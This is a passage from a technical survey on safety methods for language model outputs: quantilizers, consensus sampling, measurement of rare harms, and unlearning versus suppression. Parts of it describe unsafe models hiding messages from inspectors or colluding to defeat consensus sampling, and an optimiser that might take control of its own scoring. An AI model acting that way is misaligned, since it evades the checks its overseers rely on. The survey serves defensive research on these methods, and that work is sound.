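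Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails on two sets of mathematics problems and on multiple-choice questions in mathematics and chemistry. They used three reference models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, four reward models and up to 1,024 candidates per prompt. With best-of-n and soft best-of-n, accuracy typically rose at first and then fell as the number of candidates grew, even though the reward model's score kept rising. The cautious method avoided the fall but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails also avoided it, and reached a higher peak accuracy than the cautious method. A test on general instructions, with another reward model standing in for human judgement, showed the same pattern.

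The theory behind Best-of-Tails is weaker than these results because it compares upper bounds on the quality lost by each weighting, and a weighting with a higher bound doesn't necessarily lose more. The Hill estimator is also unreliable with fewer than about 50 candidates. More fundamentally, the spread of the scores can't show whether the highest ones are right. If a reward model gives its top scores to rare but badly wrong answers, Best-of-Tails may choose an aggressive search for that prompt.

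### Quantilizers

A quantilizer (Taylor, 2016) limits the harm from a wrong score without measuring how wrong the score is. It ranks the reference model's possible outputs by score, keeps the highest-scoring ones until their total probability reaches *q*, and samples from these in proportion to their reference probabilities. For example, it can approximate *q* = 0.01 by drawing 10,000 outputs from the reference model and choosing one at random from the top 100.

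Suppose each output also has a hidden cost that is never negative. The expected cost under the quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected cost under the reference model:

1. The quantilizer divides the probability of each output in the top group by *q* and gives every other output zero.
2. Each output's new probability is therefore at most 1/q times its reference probability.
3. Multiplying by the output's cost and adding over all outputs gives the bound. The third step requires the costs not to be negative.

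If only part of an output's probability fits in the top group, the quantilizer counts only that part, and the same inequality holds.

At *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer makes no output more than 100 times as likely as it was under the reference model. If the reference model gives a disastrous answer once in a million times, the quantilizer gives one at most once in 10,000. This bound doesn't depend on the score, so it holds even if disastrous answers get the highest scores. Best-of-100 has the same bound, because it also makes no output more than 100 times as likely.

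A KL limit gives a much weaker guarantee here. The quantilizer's divergence from the reference model is −ln 0.01, or 4.6 nats. Another distribution with the same divergence could produce the one-in-a-million disaster 38 per cent of the time.

The bound is useless when the reference model itself causes harm too often. If the reference model causes harm once in 100 answers, the bound at *q* = 0.01 is 100 per cent. The quantilizer can reach that limit, because the harmful answers could be exactly the 1 per cent with the highest scores. A larger *q* gives a better guarantee but improves the score less. At *q* = 0.5, harm is at most twice as likely as with the reference model, but the quantilizer discards only the lower-scoring half of the answers.

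Choosing *q* requires an estimate of how often the reference model causes harm, and rare harms are difficult to count. A very small *q* also may not improve the answers. A quantilizer keeps only texts that score above a threshold, so if the score has independent errors with a heavy enough tail, average quality returns to the reference model's as *q* shrinks.

### When the reference model is an imitation

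A quantilizer is safe only if its reference model is safe. The natural choice of reference is a person or group the developer trusts. But developers can't compute the probability that a person would write a given text, so they use a model trained to predict what people write.

A small KL divergence from an imitation of a person doesn't guarantee a small divergence from the person. Suppose a careful employee never reveals a password, and a model of the employee reveals it with probability one in 1,000. The divergence of the employee from the model is only 0.001 nats, so the imitation is excellent by the usual standard of training. An optimised model that reveals the password one time in ten has a divergence of 0.37 nats from the imitation, but its divergence from the employee is infinite because it sometimes does something the employee never would.

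Cohen and colleagues prove that this problem persists even with an ideal imitator, a Bayesian predictor that treats every possible computer program as a candidate explanation of the person's behaviour. Each program starts with a weight of 2^(−length in bits), so shorter programs, which are simpler explanations, count for more. The predictor then lowers the weight of programs that predict badly.

The proof runs as follows:

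1. Take any program that predicts the person well, and any event that has never happened before.
2. Write a second program that makes the same predictions until the event happens, then predicts behaviour that achieves a nearly maximal score.
3. The two programs have made identical predictions so far, so no amount of past data can favour one over the other. The second has less weight only because it is longer.
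4. The imitator must therefore reserve some probability for the switch, and an optimiser can follow the switched behaviour for a limited total divergence.

If the second program is 20 bits longer, it has about a millionth of the first one's weight, and following it incurs a penalty of about 14 nats. The extra length is a small constant plus the bits needed to describe the score, the event and how close to the maximum the score should be. The penalty applies only once, however long the optimiser then continues.

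More training data hardly helps, because it makes the simplest event that has not yet happened only slightly harder to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that this difficulty grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They also prove that behaviour with a nearly maximal score can be close to the imitator, but they only assume that such behaviour is dangerous, for example because a capable system could get that score by taking control of how people score it.

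Their experiment tests part of the argument with Mixtral 8x7B, a language model trained to predict text. One copy played a student, and a second was trained by reinforcement learning to play a teacher. The teacher's reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. The teacher could diverge from the original Mixtral by a total of 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

With a total divergence limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which the sentiment classifier rated as neutral, worth half the maximum reward each time. Most of the divergence came at the start, when the teacher had to establish the silence. After a few empty turns, Mixtral also gave further empty turns a high probability, so continuing added almost no divergence. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher did the same less consistently. In longer conversations with the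 same total limit, silence was at least as common, even though the average divergence per token was lower.

A total of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence, so the trained teacher was probably further from real teachers than from the model that imitates them. GPT-3.5 compared pairs of conversations and rated the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat teacher's 89 per cent of the time.

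The experiment shows that an optimiser can push an imitator into a simple pattern that people would rarely follow. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show the step from simple to dangerous behaviour, and that Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian predictor.

### An imitator that asks for help

One proposed solution is to replace the Bayesian imitator with a pessimistic one. A Bayesian imitator averages over all explanations of the person's behaviour, so an action gets some probability if any explanation allows it. A pessimistic imitator keeps only the explanations that are still reasonably plausible, then gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns.

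Suppose two explanations remain. One gives three actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and the other gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The pessimistic imitator takes the lower probability for each action, which gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0. These sum to 0.9, and with the remaining probability of 0.1 it stops and asks a person what to do. CP, the copyright algorithm, would instead rescale the three values to sum to 1, which is the step that lets it output a memorised book.

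If the correct explanation is among those that remain, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would, so it gives zero probability to anything the person would never do. Any optimiser's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so a limit on its divergence from the imitator also applies to its divergence from the person. Developers can make the correct explanation as likely to remain as they want by discarding explanations more slowly. This leads to more requests for help, although the requests still become rarer over time.

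No one has built such an imitator for language. The exact version is impossible to compute. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend substituting a small collection of trained models where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the collection might leave out the correct explanation. An optimiser held close to a person may also be unable to do much better than people.

### Combining several models when only some are safe

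The same idea of trusting only what several models support can work with ordinary language models. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, consider a developer who has *k* models and believes that at least *s* of them are safe, without knowing which. The others may behave in any way at all. Inspecting the output may not be enough, because a model can hide a message in an image or a weakness in a long program in ways that no inspector can detect. Consensus sampling compares probabilities instead:

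1. Choose one of the *k* models at random and draw an answer from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the *k* models gives to that answer.
3. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the average of the *s* smallest values divided by the average of all *k*.
4. If the answer fails, start again. After R failed rounds, abstain, which means returning no answer.

If three models, at least two of them safe, give an answer probabilities of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, the average of the two smallest is 0.025 and the average of all three is 0.03. The program accepts the answer with probability 0.025/0.03, or about 83 per cent. An answer with probabilities of 0.000001, 0.000001 and 0.5 is likely under only one model, as a private message from that model would be, and the program accepts it about six times in a million.

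Kalai and colleagues call the guarantee R-robustness. For any set of harmful outputs, the probability of producing one is at most R times the average probability under the *s* safest models. In each round, the probability of returning a given answer is the probability of drawing it, averaged over all *k* models, times the chance of accepting it. That average cancels, which leaves the average of the *s* smallest probabilities the models assign to the answer. This can't exceed the average over the *s* safest models, because the *s* smallest probabilities are no larger than any other *s*. Summing over all harmful outputs and R rounds proves the bound.

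If the safe models produce a certain harm once in a million answers and R is 10, the combination produces it at most once in 100,000, whatever the unsafe models do. No one has to define harm in advance. The bound applies to each prompt separately, so the risk builds up over many prompts. The bound also offers little protection against weaknesses that all the models share.

The difficulty is that the program may abstain instead of answering. The overlap between two models is the sum, over all possible answers, of the smaller of their two probabilities. If two of three models are safe and have an overlap of 0.2, the program accepts an answer in each round at least 10 per cent of the time. The chance of abstaining after R rounds is then at most 0.9^R, which is 35 per cent for R = 10 and 1 per cent for R = 44. But raising R from 10 to 44 also makes the safety bound 4.4 times weaker.

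Long texts make this much worse. Suppose two models choose between the same two words at every step, one with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the other with 0.4 and 0.6. Their overlap is 0.8 for one word but only about 0.000006 for 500 words. To guarantee an answer even half the time, R would have to be more than 200,000, which would multiply the permitted risk by the same number. Consensus sampling is therefore better suited to short or tightly constrained answers, such as a yes or no, than to essays. Kalai and colleagues' limit on abstention also requires a majority of the models to be safe. Otherwise, the unsafe models can force the program to abstain, although the limit on harm still holds.

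Their main experiment used 30 image prompts and three sources. Two were ordinary copies of the image model Janus-Pro-7B, and the third hid an invented 20-digit card number in each picture. Choosing a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one in 30 attempts. It abstained 37 per cent of the time at R = 1, 23 per cent at R = 2, 10 per cent at R = 3 and never at R = 4.

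Kalai and colleagues say that the test was easy. The two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, while independently trained models might hardly overlap at all. The third source put all its probability on a single picture, which made that picture especially easy to recognise. With only 30 attempts, the true rate of hidden messages could be as high as 12 per cent.

### Replacing abstention with a second choice

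*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which always returns an answer. The method runs the same R rounds but stores each rejected answer with its acceptance probability. If every round fails, it takes up to *s* of the rejected answers, choosing those with the highest acceptance probabilities. For each one, it adds up the largest probabilities the models gave it, counting as many models as the developer assumes to be unsafe. It then returns the answer with the highest total.

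The reasoning is that unsafe models may collude by giving good answers very low probabilities, so that the program rejects those answers. The largest probabilities for a good answer then come from safe models, so the second choice can recover it. But the same rule can favour a private message. Suppose the program rejects both answers in the three-model example after two rounds. Both remain candidates, and the rule returns the suspicious one because 0.5 is larger than 0.04.

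For this reason, the proved bound on risk has a second term, which is the probability that all R rounds fail multiplied by the probability that the second choice is harmful. The paper treats this term as negligible because, for a fixed amount of agreement between the models, the chance of R failures shrinks exponentially as R grows. But if each round succeeds 1 per cent of the time, nine rounds all fail 91 per cent of the time. The guarantee then depends almost entirely on the second choice, for which the paper proves no useful limit.

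The experiments simulated the unsafe models by altering the output probabilities of real ones. The "safe rate" is the share of final responses that came from a safe model, regardless of their content.

| | Consensus sampling | Reliable Consensus Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Safe rate, unsafe minority | 20.4% | 82.9% |
| Abstentions, unsafe minority | 71.8% | 0% |
| Safe rate, colluding models | 1.5% | 67.9% |
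| Abstentions, colluding models | 83.0% | 0% |

Abstentions seem to count against the safe rate, which makes consensus sampling look more dangerous than it was. If the percentages cover all runs, consensus sampling returned an unsafe model's answer in about 8 per cent of runs with an unsafe minority, and the reliable version in about 17 per cent. With collusion, the figures were about 16 and 32 per cent. Among the answers returned with an unsafe minority, 83 per cent of the reliable version's came from safe models, compared with 72 per cent of consensus sampling's. The reliable version is the better choice when the user needs an answer every time, and consensus sampling is better when a bad answer does more harm than no answer.

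In another version, when someone later finds that an answer was harmful, the program identifies the model that gave that answer the highest probability and leaves that model out of similar tasks. In the simulations, about 90 per cent of the models it identified were unsafe. This method requires someone to recognise the harm, which may never happen with the hidden messages and weaknesses that consensus sampling was meant to stop.

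## Is the unwanted behaviour removed or only made rarer?

The bounds for quantilizers and consensus sampling limit how often a model produces an output. People who ask for a change often want more than that. Suppose a model used to recite someone's home address and, after an adjustment, it doesn't. A developer who says the problem is fixed could mean any of these:

- The address is rarer, so the model is less likely to produce it than before.
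- The outputs match, so the model answers with about the same probabilities as the retrained model.
- The ability is gone, so restoring it would cost about as much as teaching the address to a model that never had it.

One of these claims can be true when another is false. A model that refuses every question about the person will rarely give the address, but its refusals won't match the retrained model's guesses. If the address also appears in data that the developer keeps, the retrained model will still learn it, so matching that model perfectly won't make the address rare. A model can also match the retrained model's outputs almost perfectly and keep the ability in its weights.

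Reweighting during generation can make an output rarer, and with suitable auxiliary models it can bring the distribution close to the retrained model's. It can't remove an ability, because it leaves the base model's weights unchanged, so anyone can undo the reweighting by running the base model alone.

### Measuring how rare an output is

A developer can compute the probability of a single known passage by multiplying the adjusted probabilities of its tokens, even if the result is one in a trillion. A behaviour that many different texts could show, such as a threat or an insult, is harder to measure. Developers usually sample answers and count how many a classifier marks as unwanted.

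Counting unwanted outputs in a sample works badly when they are rare. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) starts from the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard way to turn a count into a range for a probability. If *n* answers to a prompt include no unwanted ones, the upper end of the 99 per cent interval is about 5.3/*n*. So 10,000 clean answers show only that the rate is below about one in 1,900. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about 5.3 million clean answers. At that rate, a service that handles a billion requests could produce about 1,000 unwanted outputs.

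The lower end of the interval stays at zero until an unwanted answer appears. In one example, the same model and prompt gave no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so raising it makes unlikely tokens more common.

Importance sampling can estimate the probability of unwanted answers from fewer samples. It draws from a second distribution that makes those answers more likely, then weights each sample to correct for the change. Suppose unwanted answers have a total probability of one in a million, and the second distribution makes each of them 500,000 times as likely. About half of 1,000 samples will then be unwanted. Counting each unwanted sample as 1/500,000 and averaging over all 1,000 gives an estimate close to one in a million, with a typical error of about 3 per cent. Plain sampling would need about a billion answers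 for the same accuracy. However, the second distribution may miss some kinds of unwanted answer, which usually makes the estimate too low.

Nazeri and colleagues point out that earlier estimates of this kind come with no guarantee. Their method gives a guaranteed lower bound on the total probability of harmful answers. It treats every possible answer as a path through a tree that branches at each token, searches the branches that seem most likely to lead to harmful answers, and adds up the exact probabilities of the harmful ones it finds. This sum can't exceed the total, even if the search misses many harmful answers. They also assume that once an answer is harmful, no continuation makes it harmless. If a harmful opening has a probability of 0.0001, the method can therefore add 0.0001 for the whole branch without exploring it.

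The search gives a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer for one prompt at a time, and it relies on the classifier's judgement of what is harmful. The bound can disprove a claim that the model never gives harmful answers, but it can't show that they are rare, because the search may have missed most of them. Showing that they are rare requires an upper bound, which still takes a large number of samples.

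Sampling weighted towards bad outputs can also help to make them rarer. Ordinary reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad answer only when the model produces that answer during training, so it acts on the answer less as the answer becomes rarer. If the probability is one in a million, for example, 100,000 samples have a less than 10 per cent chance of including the answer.

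Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, address this by training a second model alongside the first. The second model learns to imitate

first model × exp(−score/β)

Reversing the sign of the score in the exponential tilt favours answers that score badly but that the first model is still fairly likely to give. Training then lowers the first model's probability of giving answers drawn from this reversed tilt, while raising its average score as usual.

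Drawing two sets of samples roughly doubles the computation for each update. Zhao and colleagues report that, with the same total number of samples and so half as many updates, their method balances the average score against the probability of bad outputs better than standard reinforcement learning does. The method changes the weights, but its objective rewards only making bad outputs less likely, so the result is evidence that they became rarer, not that they were removed.

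### How close restoration and suppression come to retraining

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, measured how far unlearned models are from retrained ones. They taught small open models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, one set of made-up facts to forget and another to keep. To serve as the retrained model, they trained a copy of each model on the same stream of text without the facts to forget. The experiment covered 45 combinations of model and random seed.

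The study compared restoration methods with suppression methods. Restoration methods try to return the model to its earlier state on the facts to forget. One trains the model to match the outputs it gave on those facts before it learned them, while keeping its outputs on the other facts unchanged. Another calculates how training on the unwanted facts alone would change the weights, then subtracts that change. The suppression methods tested, gradient ascent and NPO, lower the probability of the unwanted answers without setting a target for it.

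At similar levels of forgetting, the KL divergence from the retrained model was about 2 to 4 for restoration and 5 to 7 for suppression, even after Yang and Yeung tried 32 settings for the suppression methods. On TOFU, which has a published retrained model, the figures were about 0.1 for restoration and 0.7 to 1.2 for suppression. The suppression methods made the forgotten answers much less likely than they are under the retrained model, and gave too much probability to the facts the model was meant to keep.

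Yang and Yeung then found that this measure of distance was flawed because they had computed it only on the phrasings used in training. When they reworded the questions, models that looked close to the retrained one still retained many of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten. Their loss, the negative log probability of the right answer, was on average 2.82 nats lower than it would be for facts they had never learned.

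A separate test on reworded questions found leftover knowledge in 77 to 87 per cent of the models made by methods that train on outputs. These methods include the restoration method that scored 0.1 on TOFU, so that score shows a close match on the phrasings tested but may overstate the match on others. With methods that edit the weights directly, the forgetting extended to new phrasings, but the edits damaged knowledge the models were meant to keep.

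Yang and Yeung didn't test ratios between models. An expert and anti-expert trained on one phrasing could have the same weakness, because their ratio helps with a reworded question only if the small models generalise to the new wording.

### Checking the match without a retrained model

Outside an experiment, the retrained model usually doesn't exist, so Yang and Yeung designed a screen for unlearning that doesn't need it. The screen takes the model's current loss on each fact it was meant to forget and subtracts its loss on that fact before it had learned any of the facts. It does the same for made-up facts the model was never taught. The model fails if the differences are clearly lower for the facts it was meant to forget than for the made-up ones, which means it still retains the former. In all 45 cases, the screen rejected the model that had forgotten nothing, and it accepted the retrained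 model in 44.

Passing the screen is weak evidence of success, because only 28 per cent of the models that passed were statistically equivalent to one that had never learned the facts. A stricter certificate added fixed limits on damage to other knowledge, but it was useless because even the retrained model met every limit in only one of the 45 cases.

Setting the limits from the retrained model's scores worked better, certifying 38 of 820 candidates, but it requires the model that the certificate was meant to replace. Even retraining doesn't give a single exact standard. When Yang and Yeung repeated the retraining, the loss on a tenth of the facts typically changed by more than 0.93 nats.

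One test used a model that kept all its knowledge and only had a fixed penalty at its output on the answers it was supposed to forget, which is a crude form of decoding-time reweighting. This model passed every output-based check in 12 of the 45 cases.

On TOFU, the screen rejected every candidate. The retrained model's loss on the forgotten answers is only about 0.5 to 2, because their style makes them partly predictable from the other authors' answers. The loss on newly invented questions is about 8. A model would have to forget far more than the retrained model does to reach that level.

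Yang and Yeung prove a general version of this limit. Suppose two situations are identical in everything an auditor can measure, but a model can infer the forgotten fact from its retained data in only one of them. The right amount of forgetting differs between the two. Any fixed rule based on those measurements picks the same candidate in both, so it must fail in at least one if no candidate is right for both.

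### Why matching outputs leaves the ability in place

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model loses an unwanted skill when its outputs almost perfectly match those of a model that never learned it. They trained student models to imitate such a teacher, then measured how quickly the students could relearn the skill.

In the language experiment, the models had 100 million parameters and an architecture based on Google's Gemma 2. The original model trained on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, with Korean as the skill to forget. The teacher trained only on the English. In the arithmetic experiment, the original model learned all four operations. The teacher trained on addition and subtraction, with extra English text in place of multiplication and division.

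One student started from the original model's weights and another from random weights. Both were trained to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on the wanted and unwanted material, and in both cases the KL divergence fell almost to zero. Their outputs on this material were therefore almost indistinguishable, although only the first student had started with the skill.

Lee and colleagues tested how quickly both students and the teacher could relearn the forgotten material. They fine-tuned each model on it for 500 steps, at several learning rates, and focused on the fastest recovery. At every learning rate, the student that started from the original weights quickly regained the skill, while the one that started from random weights relearned it at nearly the same slow pace as the teacher.

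Matching outputs wasn't enough to remove the skill because many different settings of the weights give the same outputs. Once the outputs match, the training signal disappears, even if the parts of the network that carried out the skill are still there.

A model with only two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how this can happen. Its output is a × b, where *a* is a stored skill and *b* is a gate that controls how much the skill affects the output. The original model has a = 5 and b = 1, so its output is 5, while the teacher's output is 0. If training reduces half the squared difference between the two outputs in very small steps, a² − b² stays at its starting value of 24. Training therefore ends with b = 0 and a = √24, or about 4.9. The output matches the teacher's exactly, but nearly all of the stored skill remains.

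Suppose this model then has to relearn an output of 5. The gradient for *b*, which determines how fast *b* changes, is about 24.5 in size. In a model that starts with both weights at 0.1, the gradient for each weight is only about 0.5. The model that kept the stored skill therefore relearns much faster at first.

Ren and colleagues describe evidence of a similar effect in models unlearned by gradient ascent. After unlearning on TOFU, the model's internal representations of questions about forgotten authors form a cluster far from those of questions it has never seen. If the information were gone, the model would probably treat the two kinds of question alike. The model also fails on an ordinary question when a forgotten one is placed next to it. It seems to have learned to recognise the forgotten material and respond as if it knew nothing.

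The student in distilled Divergence Decoding also starts as a copy of the base model, so it may keep the knowledge it was meant to forget in the same way.

### Distilling into a fresh or damaged copy

A student that starts from random weights learns only from the teacher's output probabilities, so it doesn't matter if the teacher still has the unwanted skill in its weights, as long as its outputs don't show it. To test this, Lee and colleagues replaced the ideal teacher with models from three ordinary unlearning methods and distilled each one into a randomly initialised student of the same size.

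The students relearned the skill more slowly than their teachers did, some nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. A better teacher seemed to make its student more resistant to relearning. In the arithmetic test, a teacher trained to make uniform predictions on the forgotten material got 80 per cent of the wanted problems and 1.3 per cent of the unwanted ones right. A teacher made by scrambling internal activations got 62 per cent of the wanted problems and 6.8 per cent of the unwanted ones right, and its student was less resistant.

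Starting from random weights requires training a whole new model, so Lee and colleagues also developed a cheaper method, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs):

1. Suppress the unwanted skill with an existing unlearning method.
2. Make a damaged copy in which each weight is (1 − s) × the old weight + s × 0.1 × a random weight.
3. Train the damaged copy to match the suppressed model's outputs until it recovers at least 95 per cent of that model's performance on the wanted tasks, or has gone through the pretraining data once.

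The number *s* sets how much of the old model to destroy. Larger values made relearning slower but required more training to repair the damage. For Korean, resistance to relearning rose roughly in proportion to *s* and was already noticeable at 0.2. For multiplication and division, only values of at least 0.55 made a meaningful difference.

At its strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant to relearning as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and used 60 to 80 per cent of the computation that retraining took. It needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it. For a large model, UNDO still takes far too much computation to handle a single deletion request. The extra computation is much smaller if the developer already planned to distil the model, for example to make a cheaper version.

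The evidence is weaker for larger models. Lee and colleagues used UNDO to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity from Gemma 2 2B, a model with about two billion parameters. UNDO slowed relearning in every configuration, but lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by an average of 4.88 per cent. Other methods reached a similar balance between retained knowledge and resistance to relearning. Lee and colleagues suspect that the distillation was too short, because it used only 0.015 per cent as much data as the original pretraining.

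A reweighted model could also serve as the teacher, since distillation needs only the teacher's output probabilities. If the student started from random or heavily damaged weights, this could be a step towards removing the unwanted behaviour. Lee and colleagues used only single models as teachers, so distilling from a reweighted model would need its own relearning test.

### What relearning tests and probes can show

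A relearning test is hard to interpret without a comparison model that never had the ability. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained a tiny transformer with about 800,000 parameters to recite a secret, then edited its weights to stop it. When they trained the edited model on the secret again, the secret's probability rose above 0.9 within one to three training steps, depending on which weights they had edited. They take this as proof that the edits never removed the secret.

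But they compare the edited models only with the unedited one, for which they report two steps. A network this small might learn any short secret in a few steps. To rule this out, they would need to run the same test on a model that had never seen the secret, as Lee and colleagues did with Korean and arithmetic.

When the edited model was instead trained for 50 steps on background text that didn't contain the secret, it still gave the secret a probability below 0.0026. Ren and colleagues cite other studies in which further training on harmless, related data brought back forgotten information, so the result probably depends on the data and the unlearning method.

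Rupa and Andy also examined the models with a probe, a simple classifier that uses a network's internal activations. They trained it to tell memorised passages from similar ones the model hadn't memorised, then tested it on passages the probe hadn't been trained on.

In one experiment, a student model that had memorised nine secrets learned to imitate a teacher that had memorised none. The lowest probability the student gave to any of the secrets fell from 0.98 to about 0.00003, with almost no loss in general prediction quality. But the probe was still right 92.2 per cent of the time at the student's best layer, compared with 66.1 per cent at the teacher's. This fits what Lee and colleagues found, since the student started from the memorising model's weights.

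A successful probe doesn't show that anyone could recover the text. In a separate test on the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, Rupa and Andy removed the direction in the activations that the probe relied on. The probe became much less accurate at that layer, but the model still recited the passages almost as before. The probe had detected a trace of memorisation that was largely separate from the model's ability to recite the passages.

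A low probe score can also be misleading. After one of Rupa and Andy's own edits to Pythia, a newly trained probe classified every test passage wrongly. The memorised passages were still easy to identify, because reversing the probe's answers would make every one of them correct. If the edit had erased the information completely, the probe would have been right about half the time, as with random guessing.

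### Does suppression count as unlearning?

*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) argues that researchers should stop using "unlearning" for methods that only control outputs. It would reserve the term for removing the influence of a precisely specified set of training data, judged against a model retrained without that data. Making a model refuse a topic is a different task because someone has to decide what the topic includes. For example, a request to forget Stephen King could cover his life, his books or discussions of film adaptations.

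A test that counts only failures to answer is weak evidence of unlearning, because a model that refuses every question gets a perfect score. The test can also miss general skills the model gained from the data. Suppose a company trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission and later has to make the model unlearn it. The model could refuse every question in that dataset and still be better at mathematics from having trained on it. If a model retrained without the dataset would lack this improvement, unlearning has to remove it, even though it is useful.

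Yoon and colleagues class logit differences as external filters because the model's weights stay the same. Their formal definition is less clear on this point, since it lets researchers measure the distance from the retrained model by comparing outputs. UCD and Divergence Decoding aim to match the retrained model's outputs. If the auxiliary models count as part of the system, a reweighted system that matched them closely enough on every prompt could arguably meet this version of the definition.

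Suppression is easiest to justify when people can use a model only through its provider. If the provider always applies the adjustment, users see only samples from the adjusted distribution. If this distribution matched the retrained model's on every prompt, users could not find out what else the weights contain, however many prompts they tried. Making an output rare may also be enough when the harm comes from the output itself, as with an insult or a copied page.

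Ren and colleagues argue that suppressing material may be enough for many commercial uses, as long as the model doesn't reproduce it under expected conditions. Yoon and colleagues agree that keeping a model from answering is often enough if the only goal is to control its outputs.

This argument depends on the provider keeping control of the model, so it fails if someone publishes or leaks the weights. It is also weaker if customers can fine-tune the model, because suppressed abilities may return quickly. Even with full control, adjustments in practice only approximate the retrained model, and small differences can add up over many answers.

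Whether suppression is enough also depends on why removal was requested. Ren and colleagues suggest that suppression may be enough for filtering harmful knowledge, but that data protection law may demand strong guarantees of removal. A person with a legal right to have their data deleted may not be satisfied with a model that still contains the data but rarely repeats it.

Yoon and colleagues would accept a broader use of the word "unlearning" if it were qualified, as in "data unlearning" or "behaviour unlearning". Anyone claiming data unlearning would then have to compare the result with a retrained model, or explain what they used instead.
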